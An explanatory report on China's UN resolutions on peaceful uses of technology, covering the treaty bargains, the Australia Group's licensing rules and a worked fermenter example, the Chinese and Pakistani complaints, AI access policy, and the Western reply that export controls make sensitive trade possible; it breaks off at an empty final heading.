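# China's argument that AI and biotechnology restrictions harm developing countries

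## Treaty rights, export controls and the kinds of restriction in dispute

On 3 December 2026, the United Nations General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on the peaceful uses of technology, the fourth of its kind since 2021. China argues that Western export controls and other limits on access to technology deny developing countries their right to peaceful science. Western governments reply that the controls stop few exports, make sensitive trade possible and are required under Security Council law.

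The dispute began over weapons-related goods and has since widened. Wan and Cao (2026), in *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, quote a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman who linked the new resolution to the rapid development of artificial intelligence and to a growing technology gap between North and South. In this debate, an access restriction can be any rule that limits who may obtain a technology: an export licence, a sanction, a limit on data, or a company's limit on its users. The developing countries are the lower-income states of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific, and China counts itself among them.

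### The bargain in the weapons treaties

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons, and two of its articles concern trade. Article III prohibits member states from transferring such weapons to anyone or helping anyone make or acquire them. Article X commits member states to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and scientific information for peaceful purposes, and gives them the right to take part in it.

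The two articles conflict over dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. A fermenter, a closed vessel for growing microbes or cells, can be used in a vaccine programme or a weapons programme. The convention has no test for deciding which article governs a given shipment and no body to rule on it, so in practice the exporting government decides.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, on nuclear weapons, and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 make similar promises in Articles IV and XI respectively. None of the three treaties obliges a state to transfer technology, and each sets conditions that the importing state must meet first, as the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2024) explains. Under the nuclear treaty, for example, sensitive technology should go only to countries with effective safeguards, the checks that keep nuclear material in civilian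 use. A developing country therefore has a right to take part in exchange, which is much weaker than a claim to a particular machine.

The promise also has less institutional support in biology than in nuclear technology or chemistry. The International Atomic Energy Agency runs a technical cooperation programme to transfer nuclear technology to its members, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons does comparable work for chemistry. Biology has only a support unit that keeps a database of offers and requests for help. In 2022 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to develop a mechanism for carrying out Article X in full, but according to SIPRI they were still working on it in December 2024.

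No treaty covers AI in this way, so a government that cannot buy advanced chips, or whose scientists cannot use a foreign model, has no equivalent of Article X to invoke. This may be part of why General Assembly resolutions matter so much to China's argument. The first, the UN General Assembly's *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2021), reused the phrase "fullest possible exchange" and applied it to peaceful technology in general. However, such resolutions are non-binding recommendations.

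### The duty to control exports

Security Council resolution 1540 is binding because the Council adopted it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to impose obligations on every member state. The Council adopted the resolution in April 2004, when the attacks of 11 September 2001 had raised the fear of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction. The resolution's third paragraph requires all states to "develop, review and maintain appropriate effective national export and trans-shipment controls". (Trans-shipment is the passage of goods through one country on their way to another.) *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann, 2025) describes this as the first international legal requirement for states to have adequate export controls.

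Both sides can quote the resolution. Its preamble, as reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), affirms that preventing proliferation "should not hamper international cooperation" for peaceful purposes, but adds in the same sentence that peaceful goals should not become a cover for proliferation. It also welcomes the efforts of "multilateral arrangements which contribute to non-proliferation", a description that fits the groups of exporting states whose work China criticises.

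Resolution 1540 requires states to control their exports but is much less definite about what the controls should contain. It calls for "appropriate effective" controls without listing the goods they must cover, and no paragraph obliges a state to join an exporters' group or copy its rules. Governments also describe the purpose of the duty differently in the United Nations' *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2022), a collection of member states' views. Belgium refers to illicit exports to non-state actors (private groups and individuals). Canada refers more broadly to preventing the diversion of sensitive goods to non-peaceful purposes. Brockmann found in conversations and interviews that some states outside the exporters' groups believe biosafety rules and narrow trade controls on certain chemicals, viruses and toxins already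 satisfy their obligations.

### The Australia Group

Many governments use control lists written by the Australia Group, which cover goods, pathogens and equipment usable in chemical or biological weapons. The group is an export control regime, an informal group of states that agree on which sensitive goods need an export licence. Each member makes its own licensing decisions. Three other regimes work in similar ways: the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use goods.

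The Australia Group was formed in response to Iraq's use of chemical weapons in its war with Iran. A UN team found in early 1984 that Iraq had used them, and the Group's *History* records that some of the ingredients had come through legitimate trade channels. That August Australia placed export controls on eight precursors, the chemicals from which such weapons are made. Fourteen other countries introduced their own controls, but the lists did not match. According to Australia's account in the United Nations collection, buyers used intermediaries and front companies to "shop around" among suppliers, and the precursors kept arriving. Australia proposed that the governments harmonise their lists, and 15 countries and the European Commission met in Brussels in June 1985.

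Biology came later. In the early 1990s, after evidence that dual-use materials had gone to biological weapons programmes, the members extended their controls to biological agents and equipment. Today the group keeps five common lists:

- chemical weapons precursors
- chemical manufacturing facilities and equipment
- biological equipment
- human and animal pathogens and toxins
- plant pathogens

Australia Group members add items to the group's control lists only by consensus. Exporters need a licence for listed items, which the group's *Background Paper*, an older explanatory text, stresses is different from a ban. The paper interprets Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention as an obligation to prevent transfers of materials that "might assist" the making of biological weapons. Because a government cannot prevent a transfer it never examines, this interpretation provides the legal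 case for screening exports in advance.

Participation creates no legally binding obligations, and no member can veto or order another's export. Nor does membership entitle a country to anyone's goods.

The Australia Group has 42 member countries plus the European Union, according to *40th Anniversary of the Australia Group* (Wong, 2025), a statement by Australia's foreign minister. Only two states have joined since 2007, Mexico in 2013 and India in 2018. China, Russia and all African states are outside the group. An applicant must belong to the biological and chemical weapons conventions, run an effective export control system covering every listed item, and win the consent of all existing members. It must also make, export or trans-ship listed goods. Brockmann interprets this last criterion as a way to limit participation to states that would have to apply the controls in practice, which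 excludes those that only receive the goods. A country that only buys fermenters therefore has no vote on the list that governs their sale, although the lists are public and the group says it engages with around 50 non-member states a year.

Since 2014, non-members have been able to declare that they adhere to the guidelines and lists. The declaration does not require a vote of the members or make the state a member. Only Kazakhstan had made one by mid-2025.

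### A licence application, step by step

Suppose a public laboratory in West Africa plans to produce a livestock vaccine and orders a 50-litre fermenter from a manufacturer in an Australia Group country. Existing rules would apply to this order.

The manufacturer first checks whether the item is on a list. The Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2025) covers fermenters with an internal volume of 20 litres or more that can grow microorganisms, or live cells for producing viruses or toxins, without releasing aerosols. A 50-litre vessel of the usual closed design meets this description, so the manufacturer applies to its own government for a licence. The application names the laboratory as the end user and vaccine production as the end use. If a distributor handles the sale, officials may look for a certificate that identifies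 both the importer and the final user.

Officials then weigh the request against a list of factors in the Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015), to which they may add their own. Some factors concern the buyer and the deal: whether a 50-litre vessel suits the stated purpose, whether anyone in the transaction has taken part in clandestine procurement, whether another government has refused this laboratory before, and whether the laboratory can store and handle the equipment securely. Others concern the aims of the country's biological activities and how well its export controls work. The laboratory can do little about these, so a blameless institute in a state with weak export controls may face a harder examination than it would elsewhere. Governments may also speed up licences for destinations that they judge to have "consistently excellent"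 non-proliferation records.

The government must also satisfy itself about re-export, for instance by obtaining an assurance that the laboratory will not pass the fermenter to a third country without the government's consent. Under the "no undercut" policy, if another member has refused to license equipment with similar specifications for the same laboratory, and that refusal still stands, the government must consult that member before it approves the sale. It may still approve the sale afterwards.

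Under the guidelines, the government refuses the licence if it judges that the fermenter is meant for a weapons programme or terrorism, or that there is a significant risk of diversion. Otherwise the sale goes ahead, perhaps with conditions. Approval also covers the minimum technical information the laboratory needs to install, run, maintain and repair the machine. The guidelines set no deadline for the decision and do not let a rejected buyer appeal to the group. National law governs deadlines and appeals.

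If the order were instead for six fermenters of 15 litres each, none would be on the list, and ordinarily none would need a licence. A catch-all control can still apply, requiring a licence for unlisted goods when the exporter or the government suspects a dangerous use. The manufacturer must apply for a licence if the authorities inform it that the vessels may be intended for biological weapons. If the manufacturer itself knows of such an intention, it must notify the authorities, who decide whether to require a licence. Even small fermenters can attract scrutiny, because the Australia Group includes those under 20 litres among the items that governments should bring to industry's attention, with emphasis on aggregate orders and designs for combined systems.

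Catch-all decisions are harder for a buyer to foresee than list-based ones because they depend on suspicion and intelligence that the buyer may never see. They are also less uniform, because the no-undercut policy does not apply to catch-all refusals. One member can sell an item that another has just refused to sell, without consulting that member.

### Four kinds of access restriction

The fermenter case illustrates only one kind of restriction, licensing under regime lists. Several governments agree on a list of sensitive goods, which is the same for every destination, and each exporting state judges applications one at a time.

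Other controls restrict sales to named countries or firms. One government, or a few acting together, imposes them, often to keep a rival from gaining a military or technological advantage. The main example in this dispute is the American controls on exports of advanced semiconductors, chipmaking equipment and quantum computers to China. The two kinds of control can look alike to a buyer, because the same officials may process both kinds of licence and the Australia Group guidelines expressly leave each government free to restrict exports for other reasons of public policy, so long as it respects its treaty obligations.

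Sanctions and embargoes prohibit or limit dealings with a state, company or person, usually in response to the target's conduct. The Security Council imposes some of them, and these bind every state. Its resolution 1718 of 2006, for example, bars supplies for North Korea's weapons programmes. Individual states or groups of states impose others without the Council's authority, and China and its allies call these unilateral coercive measures. In the United Nations collection, Belarus also applies the term to pressure that discourages potential exporters from supplying a sanctioned country at all, which can stop a sale even where no rule forbids the goods.

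The fourth kind is limits that funders or companies place on data and AI models. A research funder may decide which foreign scientists can access a genetic database, and an AI company may decline to serve users in certain countries or withhold some biological functions from most customers. These decisions may not involve an export licence or an exporters' group.

Participants in the debate tend to conflate the four kinds of restriction. Brockmann observes that support for China's resolutions draws on grievances about sanctions, national controls and particular licensing decisions, "all subsumed under the heading of export controls". The distinction matters because reforming the Australia Group would not help a laboratory whose supplier fears sanctions, or open a closed database.

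### The Chinese texts by date

The four peaceful-uses resolutions are all titled "Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security". The list also includes China's initiative on AI and a set of biosecurity guidelines that China promotes alongside the resolutions.

- 2021: the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines.
- 24 December 2021: UN General Assembly resolution 76/234, the first peaceful-uses resolution.
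- 7 December 2022: resolution 77/96, the second.
- 2023: the Global AI Governance Initiative.
- 2 December 2024: resolution 79/80, the third, issued as the UN General Assembly's *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2024).
- 3 December 2026: the fourth. The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, had approved the text on 31 October, Beijing time, according to Yicai's *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026).

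## China's case that restrictions hold back developing countries

In 2021, China submitted the first peaceful-uses resolution. It was China's first arms control proposal at the United Nations in 30 years, according to Zhang (2021), in *UN General Assembly panel adopts China's draft arms-control resolution*. The two-page resolution gave few reasons, but China explained its position the following April in its contribution to the UN's collection of member states' views. China argued that every state has a right to peaceful technology, and that some states restrict this technology for political ends in the name of non-proliferation. It said that developing countries lose most, and that all states should therefore negotiate the rules together at the UN.

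### The right to peaceful technology

China describes the peaceful use of science, and cooperation in it, as "inalienable rights of all countries conferred by international law". It derives these rights from the three weapons treaties and from resolutions of the General Assembly and the Security Council. China says states also have a duty to promote cooperation and should not sacrifice peaceful use for non-proliferation. It accepts that these rights do not release a state from its non-proliferation obligations, and that each state keeps sovereignty over its export controls.

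China extends the separate promises in treaties on biology, chemistry and nuclear technology into a general right covering all science and technology, including AI and semiconductors. That right is easier to defend as a political principle than as a reading of existing law.

### Restrictions for political reasons

China attributes the problem to "a Cold War mentality and geopolitical motivations" on the part of "certain States", which it does not name. These states, it argues, have abandoned the original purpose of non-proliferation and now treat technology as a contest between democracy and authoritarianism. It objects to seven practices:

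- discrediting and suppressing foreign governments and organisations on the pretext of non-proliferation, national security or human rights
- stretching catch-all controls to block ordinary trade in goods that are on no control list
- drawing up discriminatory blacklists, imposing unilateral sanctions and applying national laws to conduct abroad
- "decoupling", or cutting technological ties, by blocking transfers to particular countries in AI, the digital economy, semiconductors, nuclear energy, aerospace and biomedicine
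- hindering researchers through visa refusals, background checks and limits on overseas study, on the pretext of controlling the transfer of know-how
- turning the export control regimes into a new COCOM, the Cold War committee through which the United States and its allies withheld technology from the Soviet bloc
- keeping developing countries out of the setting of technical standards and rules, particularly for emerging technologies

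Most of these restrictions are decisions by individual governments. The Australia Group's common control lists, which apply to every destination, barely appear among them. China credits the four export control regimes with "important roles" in non-proliferation and acknowledges that it draws on their control lists. It belongs to one of them, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and offers dialogue to the other three.

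China argues that too few countries take part in the regimes, that members disclose too little, and that they decide among themselves which goods to control, although the decision affects everyone. It wants exporters, importers and users to negotiate these questions together. It also fears that some members will use the regimes to spread their own national policies among allies.

The charge of political motive is strongest against controls on named countries. It is weaker against a list that covers a 50-litre fermenter wherever the buyer is. Catch-all controls fall in between, because the buyer cannot tell whether a suspicion is well-founded or political.

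### The losses of developing countries

To show that developing countries lose most, China largely cites those countries' own complaints. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing states formed outside the Cold War blocs, has protested against undue restrictions at every summit since 1998. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many developing countries reported repeated obstacles to obtaining supplies, medicines and the technology for vaccine research. China adds that certain states have gone beyond what Security Council sanctions require, worsening humanitarian crises in the countries concerned.

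The submission describes China's own losses in more detail. It says that China, "as the largest developing country", has faced sanctions, control lists and revised export rules that aim to cut off its supply of semiconductor and biomedical technology. It also says that other governments have come under political pressure to stop their companies from selling high-technology goods to China.

The claim that restrictions hold back developing countries is the weakest part of the submission. It identifies no licence that a government refused, no laboratory that went without equipment and no product that a poor country failed to obtain. The losses it describes in most detail are those of a major technological power, and a ban on selling advanced chips to China does not in itself prevent a laboratory in Burundi from getting a fermenter. The submission does suggest that pressure on third countries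 to limit trade and research with China also harms those countries, but it does not estimate how much.

### Rules negotiated by all states

China asks the export control regimes to admit "all interested and eligible States", to explain to the rest of the world why they tighten particular controls, and to seek other states' views when they do. It does not ask for the regimes to be abolished, and the word "eligible" leaves room for entry conditions.

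It also calls for a standing discussion in the General Assembly. Its options include a yearly meeting of the First Committee, perhaps with the Second Committee, which deals with economic questions; a high-level conference every two years; and a working group open to all members or a smaller group of government experts. States could voluntarily report how they promote peaceful uses and what difficulties they face.

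The most ambitious proposal is a "universal, comprehensive and non-discriminatory regime" within the framework of the General Assembly, which states would create through multilateral negotiations. It could have four main functions:

- regular dialogue and coordination of policy
- matching requests for technology and assistance with the resources available
- running a voluntary fund for peaceful uses
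- hosting discussions on export control rules and lists that would apply to everyone

China suggests that governments explore whether this is feasible. The submission does not explain how members would agree on a list, what would happen if they failed to, or whether an agreed list would take precedence over the existing regimes. Buyers would have no new way to challenge a refusal. As described, the body would provide a forum and a fund, while exporting governments would continue to decide licences.

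### Pakistan's argument about duties without a voice

Pakistan makes a sharper case in the same collection. It starts from the bargain in the weapons treaties, in which states accepted limits on weapons in return for access to peaceful technology. Pakistan argues that, apart from the Chemical Weapons Convention, these treaties require controls without specifying which goods to control, so individual governments and "exclusive cartels of suppliers" decide instead. A country outside these supplier groups must therefore meet every treaty obligation but has no say in the rules that govern its access to technology.

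This objection applies even if every licensing decision is fair, because importing countries are still affected by lists they had no part in writing, as the Australia Group's admission rules show. The argument is limited, however, because the regimes' members have the same treaty duties as everyone else and their lists do not legally bind outsiders. Non-members lack a say over other countries' exports, but not over their own obligations.

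Pakistan also accuses the suppliers of applying even their own standards inconsistently. It says refusals have "become the norm" and extend to basic goods for health, safety and education. According to Pakistan, governments claim to judge each application on its merits but keep lists, some unannounced, of countries and organisations they expect to refuse. Buyers on these lists may be refused even if they offer assurances and inspections. Pakistan gives no examples of refused goods, so these claims are hard to check from its submission alone.

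As an example of favouritism, Pakistan cites the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 2008 decision to exempt one country from its guidelines. Pakistan does not name the country, but it is plainly India. Pakistan argues that the exemption let India buy nuclear fuel abroad and keep its domestic uranium for weapons. This complaint that the suppliers were too lenient is a little at odds with the demand for wider access, but both reflect the claim that political preference, rather than risk, decides who may buy.

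Pakistan proposes correspondingly stronger remedies than China does. All parties to the treaties would write the guidelines and control lists by consensus. Governments would give up "arbitrary entity listings" and exemptions, and a UN-based mechanism would review refusals that deprive countries of technology essential to their development. A rejected buyer's government could contest the refusal there, an option that neither the Australia Group nor China's proposed regime offers. Pakistan warns that without such changes developing countries will fall further behind as AI, quantum computing and other new technologies advance.

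Not every developing country shares this view. The Philippines also calls peaceful use an inalienable right, but it "does not consider multilateral export control regimes to be undue restrictions". It regards them as voluntary technical arrangements and bases its national list on European Union lists that draw on the regimes' work. The Philippines sees export controls as an expression of sovereignty, so a country outside the regimes may have its own reasons for using their lists.

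### How the resolutions changed

The resolutions are more cautious than either submission. In the operative paragraph of the first, the United Nations General Assembly urged states not to maintain restrictions "incompatible with the obligations undertaken". A government that regards export licensing as part of its treaty obligations can accept that sentence without changing anything. The preamble is more demanding than the operative paragraph. It notes with concern that "undue restrictions", which it does not define, "persist" on exports to developing countries. It also calls for control arrangements to be "open to participation by all States" and to ensure that "no restrictions are imposed" on peaceful technology that developing countries need for sustainable development. Read literally, this would rule out even a justified restriction if the stated purpose was peaceful and the need was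 real.

The 2022 United Nations resolution kept all of these phrases but strengthened the language of rights around them. The 2021 text had recognised a right to take part in exchange "in accordance with relevant international obligations", and the 2022 text dropped that condition. The Assembly also changed a warning against misusing the "goals" of peaceful utilisation to one against abusing the "right" to peaceful uses, and added that all countries are entitled to benefit from science and technology. Instead of again requesting a report, it called for continued dialogue on gaps, challenges and ways of strengthening cooperation.

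The 2024 resolution describes undue restrictions as "increasing", whereas earlier versions said only that they persist. It also adds a reference to unilateral coercive measures, which brings in sanctions where earlier versions had dealt with exports, and it suggests guiding principles for peaceful uses. But it softens the demand that control arrangements be open to all states. None of these three resolutions mentions AI by name.

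The sponsors also changed. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *The 76th UNGA First Committee Adopted Resolution Promoting International Cooperation* (2021), listed 27 sponsors for the first resolution, 13 of them African. The UN General Assembly record of the 2024 draft lists 35 sponsors, 20 of them African. Nigeria, Rwanda and Uganda were among the new sponsors. Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa sponsored neither text. Kazakhstan, the only state that has declared that it follows the Australia Group's guidelines, sponsored the first resolution but not the 2024 draft.

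In remarks carried by Yicai, China's foreign ministry said the main demands of the 2026 resolution are that states balance development with security, strengthen the role of the UN, protect developing countries' right to use technology peacefully, and avoid restrictions that conflict with their own international obligations. The last point repeats the operative demand of the 2021 resolution. The ministry did not attribute any clause on AI to the new resolution, and its summary is too general to show whether the text mentions AI or how the wording differs from that of 2024. The ministry called carrying out the resolution a priority of the Global Security Initiative, President Xi Jinping's programme for international security.

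### The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines

The biosecurity guidelines that China promotes alongside the resolutions differ from them in origin and purpose. The guidelines grew out of a model code of conduct for biologists that China and Pakistan proposed in 2016, based on work by scholars at Tianjin University. From January 2021 the university revised the code with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, an American research centre, and the InterAcademy Partnership (IAP), a global network of science academies. *IAP endorses Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines*, published by the partnership, records that they worked "in close liaison" with the US State Department and China's foreign ministry. About 20 international experts reviewed drafts at two online workshops, and the IAP endorsed the result that July.

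China and Pakistan's *The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists* (2021) reproduces the ten principles in full. They are voluntary, and institutions may adapt them. Scientists should:

1. use biology for peaceful purposes and guard against malicious use
2. know and obey the relevant laws and norms
3. conduct research with integrity and awareness that others could misuse it
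4. protect human and animal research participants
5. identify and manage risks at every stage of research
6. keep themselves and their colleagues trained in law and ethics
7. weigh benefits against possible harm when they publish
8. explain their work and its risks to the public

Under the ninth principle, institutions should ensure that nobody uses their expertise, equipment or facilities to cause harm. The tenth, on international cooperation, encourages scientists and institutions to collaborate on peaceful innovation, share good practice in biosecurity and offer expertise and help when a biological threat arises.

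The guidelines do not mention export controls. The tenth principle encourages scientists to cooperate, but it does not entitle any state to equipment or require any government to approve a sale. Other principles are compatible with controls. One asks scientists to obey domestic law, which includes export law, and the third calls for measures against the misuse of biological "products, data, expertise, or equipment", which export licensing offices also try to prevent.

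Chinese officials connect the guidelines with peaceful uses in their speeches. China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, emphasized risk when introducing the guidelines in Geneva in 2021, saying that biotechnology gives people new means to understand and change the world but also brings biosecurity threats (Wang, *China proposes global code of conduct on biosecurity*). In *Thematic Debate on Other Weapons of Mass Destruction*, the Chinese ambassador Shen (2025) also began with risk, recommending the guidelines as an answer to the possible misuse of biology, but later called on states to implement the peaceful-uses resolution, Article X and Security Council resolution 1540 "in an integrated manner".

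To argue for freer trade in biotechnology, China has to show that it takes misuse seriously, and a code of conduct drafted with American scientists helps it do so. However, Shen did not propose replacing export licences with codes of conduct, and the American participants did not endorse any position on trade by helping to write them.

### Extending the argument to AI

The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in 2023, applies the argument to AI. It holds that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, should have equal rights to develop and use the technology. It calls for sharing knowledge and making AI available to the public on open-source terms, which allow anyone to use and modify it. China opposes forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries' AI development, and disrupting supply chains through "technological monopolies" and unilateral coercive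 measures. The initiative also calls for developing countries to have more representation and a stronger voice in governing AI.

The initiative's reference to exclusive groups corresponds to the "new COCOM" in China's 2022 submission, and its demand for a voice resembles the submission's complaint about the regimes. Its phrases on open source and monopolies also concern companies, whereas the peaceful-uses resolutions address only states. But the initiative is a statement of Chinese policy, so it does not oblige governments or companies to provide anything.

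In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on AI capacity-building, meaning help with the skills, infrastructure and institutions that countries need to use AI. It passed without a vote and with American support. The resolution calls for an open and non-discriminatory business environment, but its main subject is assistance. Member states evidently found it easier to agree on helping countries use AI than on lifting restrictions.

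In *Thematic Debate on Other disarmament measures and international security*, Ambassador Shen (2025) cited the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which a conference in Shanghai had released that July, and invited countries to help prepare a World AI Cooperation Organization. Shen described AI as a potential "international public good" and called for lifting undue export controls and for work on guiding principles for peaceful uses. China has also started to offer training. In the debate on other weapons of mass destruction, Shen said a workshop in Shanghai, held with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, was that body's first on building AI capacity.

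By late 2026 Russia was making a similar argument at the UN. It drafted a resolution on the non-military uses of AI. According to the news agency Sputnik's *尽管西方反对，俄罗斯仍在联合国推动通过一项人工智能决议* (2026), the draft states that the technology should not be the exclusive privilege of a few countries or companies, and calls for wider access for developing countries. The Second Committee approved it in November by 79 votes to 57, over American and European objections, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). By contrast, UN members had agreed on China's capacity-building text two years earlier.

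China's foreign ministry itself linked AI to export controls in its remarks of 4 December 2026 on the fourth peaceful-uses resolution. Wan and Cao report that its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, pointed to AI and the gap between North and South, and condemned the abuse of export controls, the piling of restrictions on other countries and the building of a technological "iron curtain". The Cold War image matches the 2022 warning about COCOM. It fits a division between rival blocs, with China as the main target of the controls, better than it fits a poor country's difficulty in buying laboratory equipment.

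## The Western reply that controls make peaceful trade possible

Western governments reject China's premise that the export control regimes discriminate against developing countries. Australia, which chairs the Australia Group, told the UN in 2022 that the first resolution relied on this "incorrect" premise. The United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Norway and the European Union made related arguments in the same UN collection. These governments mainly defend the four regimes and national licensing, and say little about sanctions or about controls aimed at a single country.

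### Trust as a condition of trade

The 2021 resolution asked governments how to balance non-proliferation and peaceful uses. The United States and the EU call this a "false dichotomy". In their view, suppliers sell sensitive goods only when they trust the end use, and licensing provides that trust. The United States expects that if the system weakened, some suppliers would sell less for fear of helping a weapons programme or being accused of it, and less careful suppliers would take on riskier business.

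The American submission cites nuclear research reactors, which produce isotopes for medicine and neutron beams for studying materials. Suppliers can sell the equipment and fuel because safeguards assure them that buyers will not divert either to undeclared nuclear work. The Philippines, a developing country outside the regimes, hopes that its own trade controls will attract investment in high-value technology. SIPRI (2024) reports that some states also cite studies linking the adoption of export controls to greater participation in high-technology trade. This correlation alone is weak evidence, because countries that already trade in such goods have the most reason to adopt controls.

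China can answer that it never asked states to choose between non-proliferation and peaceful uses. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Working Paper on UNGA Resolution "Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses"* (2024) describes the aim as advancing both "in a coordinated way", which is close to the Western position. The two sides disagree about whether every honest buyer can earn an exporter's trust. Pakistan says some cannot, whatever assurances they give.

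The reactor example also depends on international inspectors. The Biological Weapons Convention has none, so a government licensing the export of a fermenter must rely on its own opinion of the buyer. The United Kingdom wants to revive negotiations on verification for the convention. If the negotiations succeeded, a laboratory could show that its work was peaceful, whatever an exporting government thought of its country.

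### The evidence on refusals

Western governments also say that nobody has demonstrated the harm. Germany sees "no factual evidence" of undue restrictions, and Norway finds no evidence that the non-proliferation system holds back any country's development. Australia goes further, saying there is no evidence that any government has ever denied a peaceful export because it collaborated in the Australia Group or another regime.

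Australia's claim depends heavily on its wording. Every refusal is a national decision, even when officials use a regime's list and information from another member. Australia also says that governments refuse listed goods only when they see an unacceptable risk of use in a weapons programme. If officials misjudged an innocent laboratory, they would therefore record that they had stopped a dangerous export rather than a peaceful one.

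The United States says that export controls apply to 1 per cent or less of world trade, and that officials have denied licence applications within that share at "single-digit percentage rates" for decades. The EU reports that in 2019 it controlled trade worth more than €50 billion, or 2.2 per cent of its exports to the rest of the world. Its members refused 603 exports, worth 0.02 per cent of all exports to the rest of the world. The refusals were about 0.9 per cent of controlled trade by value, or very roughly €450 million.

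These numbers are small, but a denial rate includes only applications that reach a licensing office. Suppose 100 laboratories want a controlled fermenter. Thirty never apply, because they expect a refusal or no manufacturer will deal with them. The other seventy apply through a manufacturer, and officials refuse four. The denial rate is just under 6 per cent, but 34 of the 100 laboratories have no fermenter.

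The figures leave out other losses as well:

- An approval counts as a success even if it takes a year and the project loses its funding in the meantime.
- A catch-all refusal concerns goods on no list, so those goods fall outside the share of trade that governments normally describe as controlled.
- A measure by value gives little weight to a cheap part or reagent, although a laboratory may be unable to work without it.
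- An average for all destinations can hide a much higher refusal rate for one country.

None of this proves that the hidden losses are large. Laboratories also fail to order equipment because they lack money or trained staff, and some refusals stop real weapons procurement. SIPRI found that the 2024 UN debate focused mostly on trade shares and licence numbers and did little to show how well the existing channels for sharing technology work. SIPRI describes supplier restrictions as one obstacle among many and says sanctions often matter more than export controls.

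Canada, the United States and the EU add that the comprehensive reviews of Security Council resolution 1540 have found no undue restrictions. However, those reviews examine how well governments carry out the resolution and do not survey buyers, so they are only modest evidence that buyers suffer no harm.

### National decisions and resolution 1540

Third, Australia says the resolution threatens every state's right to protect its security by regulating its exports, alone or with others. Germany derives that right from the weapons treaties. Each party has promised not to help anyone obtain weapons of mass destruction, so each must judge for itself whether a particular sale would break that promise. Resolution 1540 also requires all states to have effective controls.

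Norway adds that the Security Council has used the regimes' lists to define goods that states may not send to North Korea and Iran. This gives the lists more authority than private agreements among suppliers, at least for those two countries.

China has already conceded much of the Western argument, since it accepts non-proliferation duties and national sovereignty over export controls. The United States warns that a new body approving licences would replace national decisions with multilateral ones, but the regime China proposed would not approve licences. The American objection applies better to Pakistan's idea of a UN review of licence refusals.

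China's supporters can also reply that a state with the sovereign right to decide can still decide improperly. The Philippines defends the regimes but still says that controls can become undue restrictions if a state imposes them unilaterally and "for coercive political purposes", outside legitimate security needs or international non-proliferation work. This standard is more precise than anything in the Chinese resolutions, and it would leave most Australia Group licensing alone but open some national controls to challenge.

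Germany says that the Security Council's 1540 committee is already a forum for such questions and can discuss and adapt non-proliferation policy. Only the Council's fifteen members sit on the committee, so China always has a seat but most developing countries do not. The committee therefore does little to answer Pakistan's complaint about having duties but no say.

### Shared intelligence and open membership

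Australia argues that opening the regimes to everyone would reduce access to technology. Members share information about front companies, suspicious buyers and changing methods of deception. If states that wanted such weapons could join or demand to see this information, members would share less of it. Licensing officers would then know less about each buyer and would refuse more sales to be safe. Australia says shared information also prevents mistaken refusals, because it can show that a buyer is legitimate.

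This is a plausible account of how officials behave when they are uncertain, although Australia gives no example. The regimes' recent history gives it some support. The regimes make major decisions by consensus, and Russia belongs to three of the four. SIPRI reports that agreement has often been very hard to reach since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and that Russia has reportedly vetoed new entries on the Wassenaar Arrangement's control list. Decisions could stall more often if the regimes had more members and more of them were rivals.

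But the same history shows that limiting membership does not guarantee trust. Italy, which supports the regimes, acknowledges that many countries would like to join and that the consensus rule makes this "quite difficult". China asked the regimes to admit "eligible" states, a term that need not cover a state with a secret weapons programme. It also asked members to explain why they tighten controls, and they could do much of that without revealing intelligence about particular buyers.

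The Australian argument applied less to the 2024 resolution, which no longer called for arrangements open to all states, only for ones that are "transparent and inclusive, in line with their respective mandates". SIPRI found few if any signs that the resolutions had damaged the regimes' practical work. It was more concerned that emerging economies might stop adopting the regimes' standards, which depend on voluntary use by non-members.

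### Development and disarmament

The fifth argument is that a disarmament committee is the wrong place for the discussion. Australia wants the UN to pursue technology for development in bodies such as the Second Committee, because a disarmament committee would add "unnecessary challenges, sensitivities and distractions". The Netherlands would send even complaints about undue restrictions to those bodies.

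China can easily answer this objection, because it has suggested joint meetings of the two committees. Its supporters can add that governments justify the restrictions on security grounds, so economic diplomats alone could not judge them. India (2024), which belongs to the Australia Group and abstained on the 2024 resolution, described the link between disarmament and development as "well established".

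Western governments propose help with export controls instead. Australia suggests that the UN could match states that have weak controls with states that can help, giving priority to those where better controls would most reduce proliferation. The EU already supports partner countries through centres of excellence on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in 64 countries, and through a separate export control programme. Better controls may make suppliers more willing to sell to a country, but the country would still need money for equipment such as fermenters. According to SIPRI, the Group of 77, a coalition of developing states, has complained of a similar imbalance between money for security and money for peaceful uses at bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency.

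Some Western assistance provides technology more directly. The United States says it gave the agency more than $270 million for its Technical Cooperation Fund between 2010 and 2022, and more than $250 million in other support for its work on peaceful uses. The US National Institutes of Health also licensed 11 COVID-19 research tools and early vaccine and diagnostic candidates through UN-backed schemes, so that manufacturers in poorer countries could use them.

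### China's own interest

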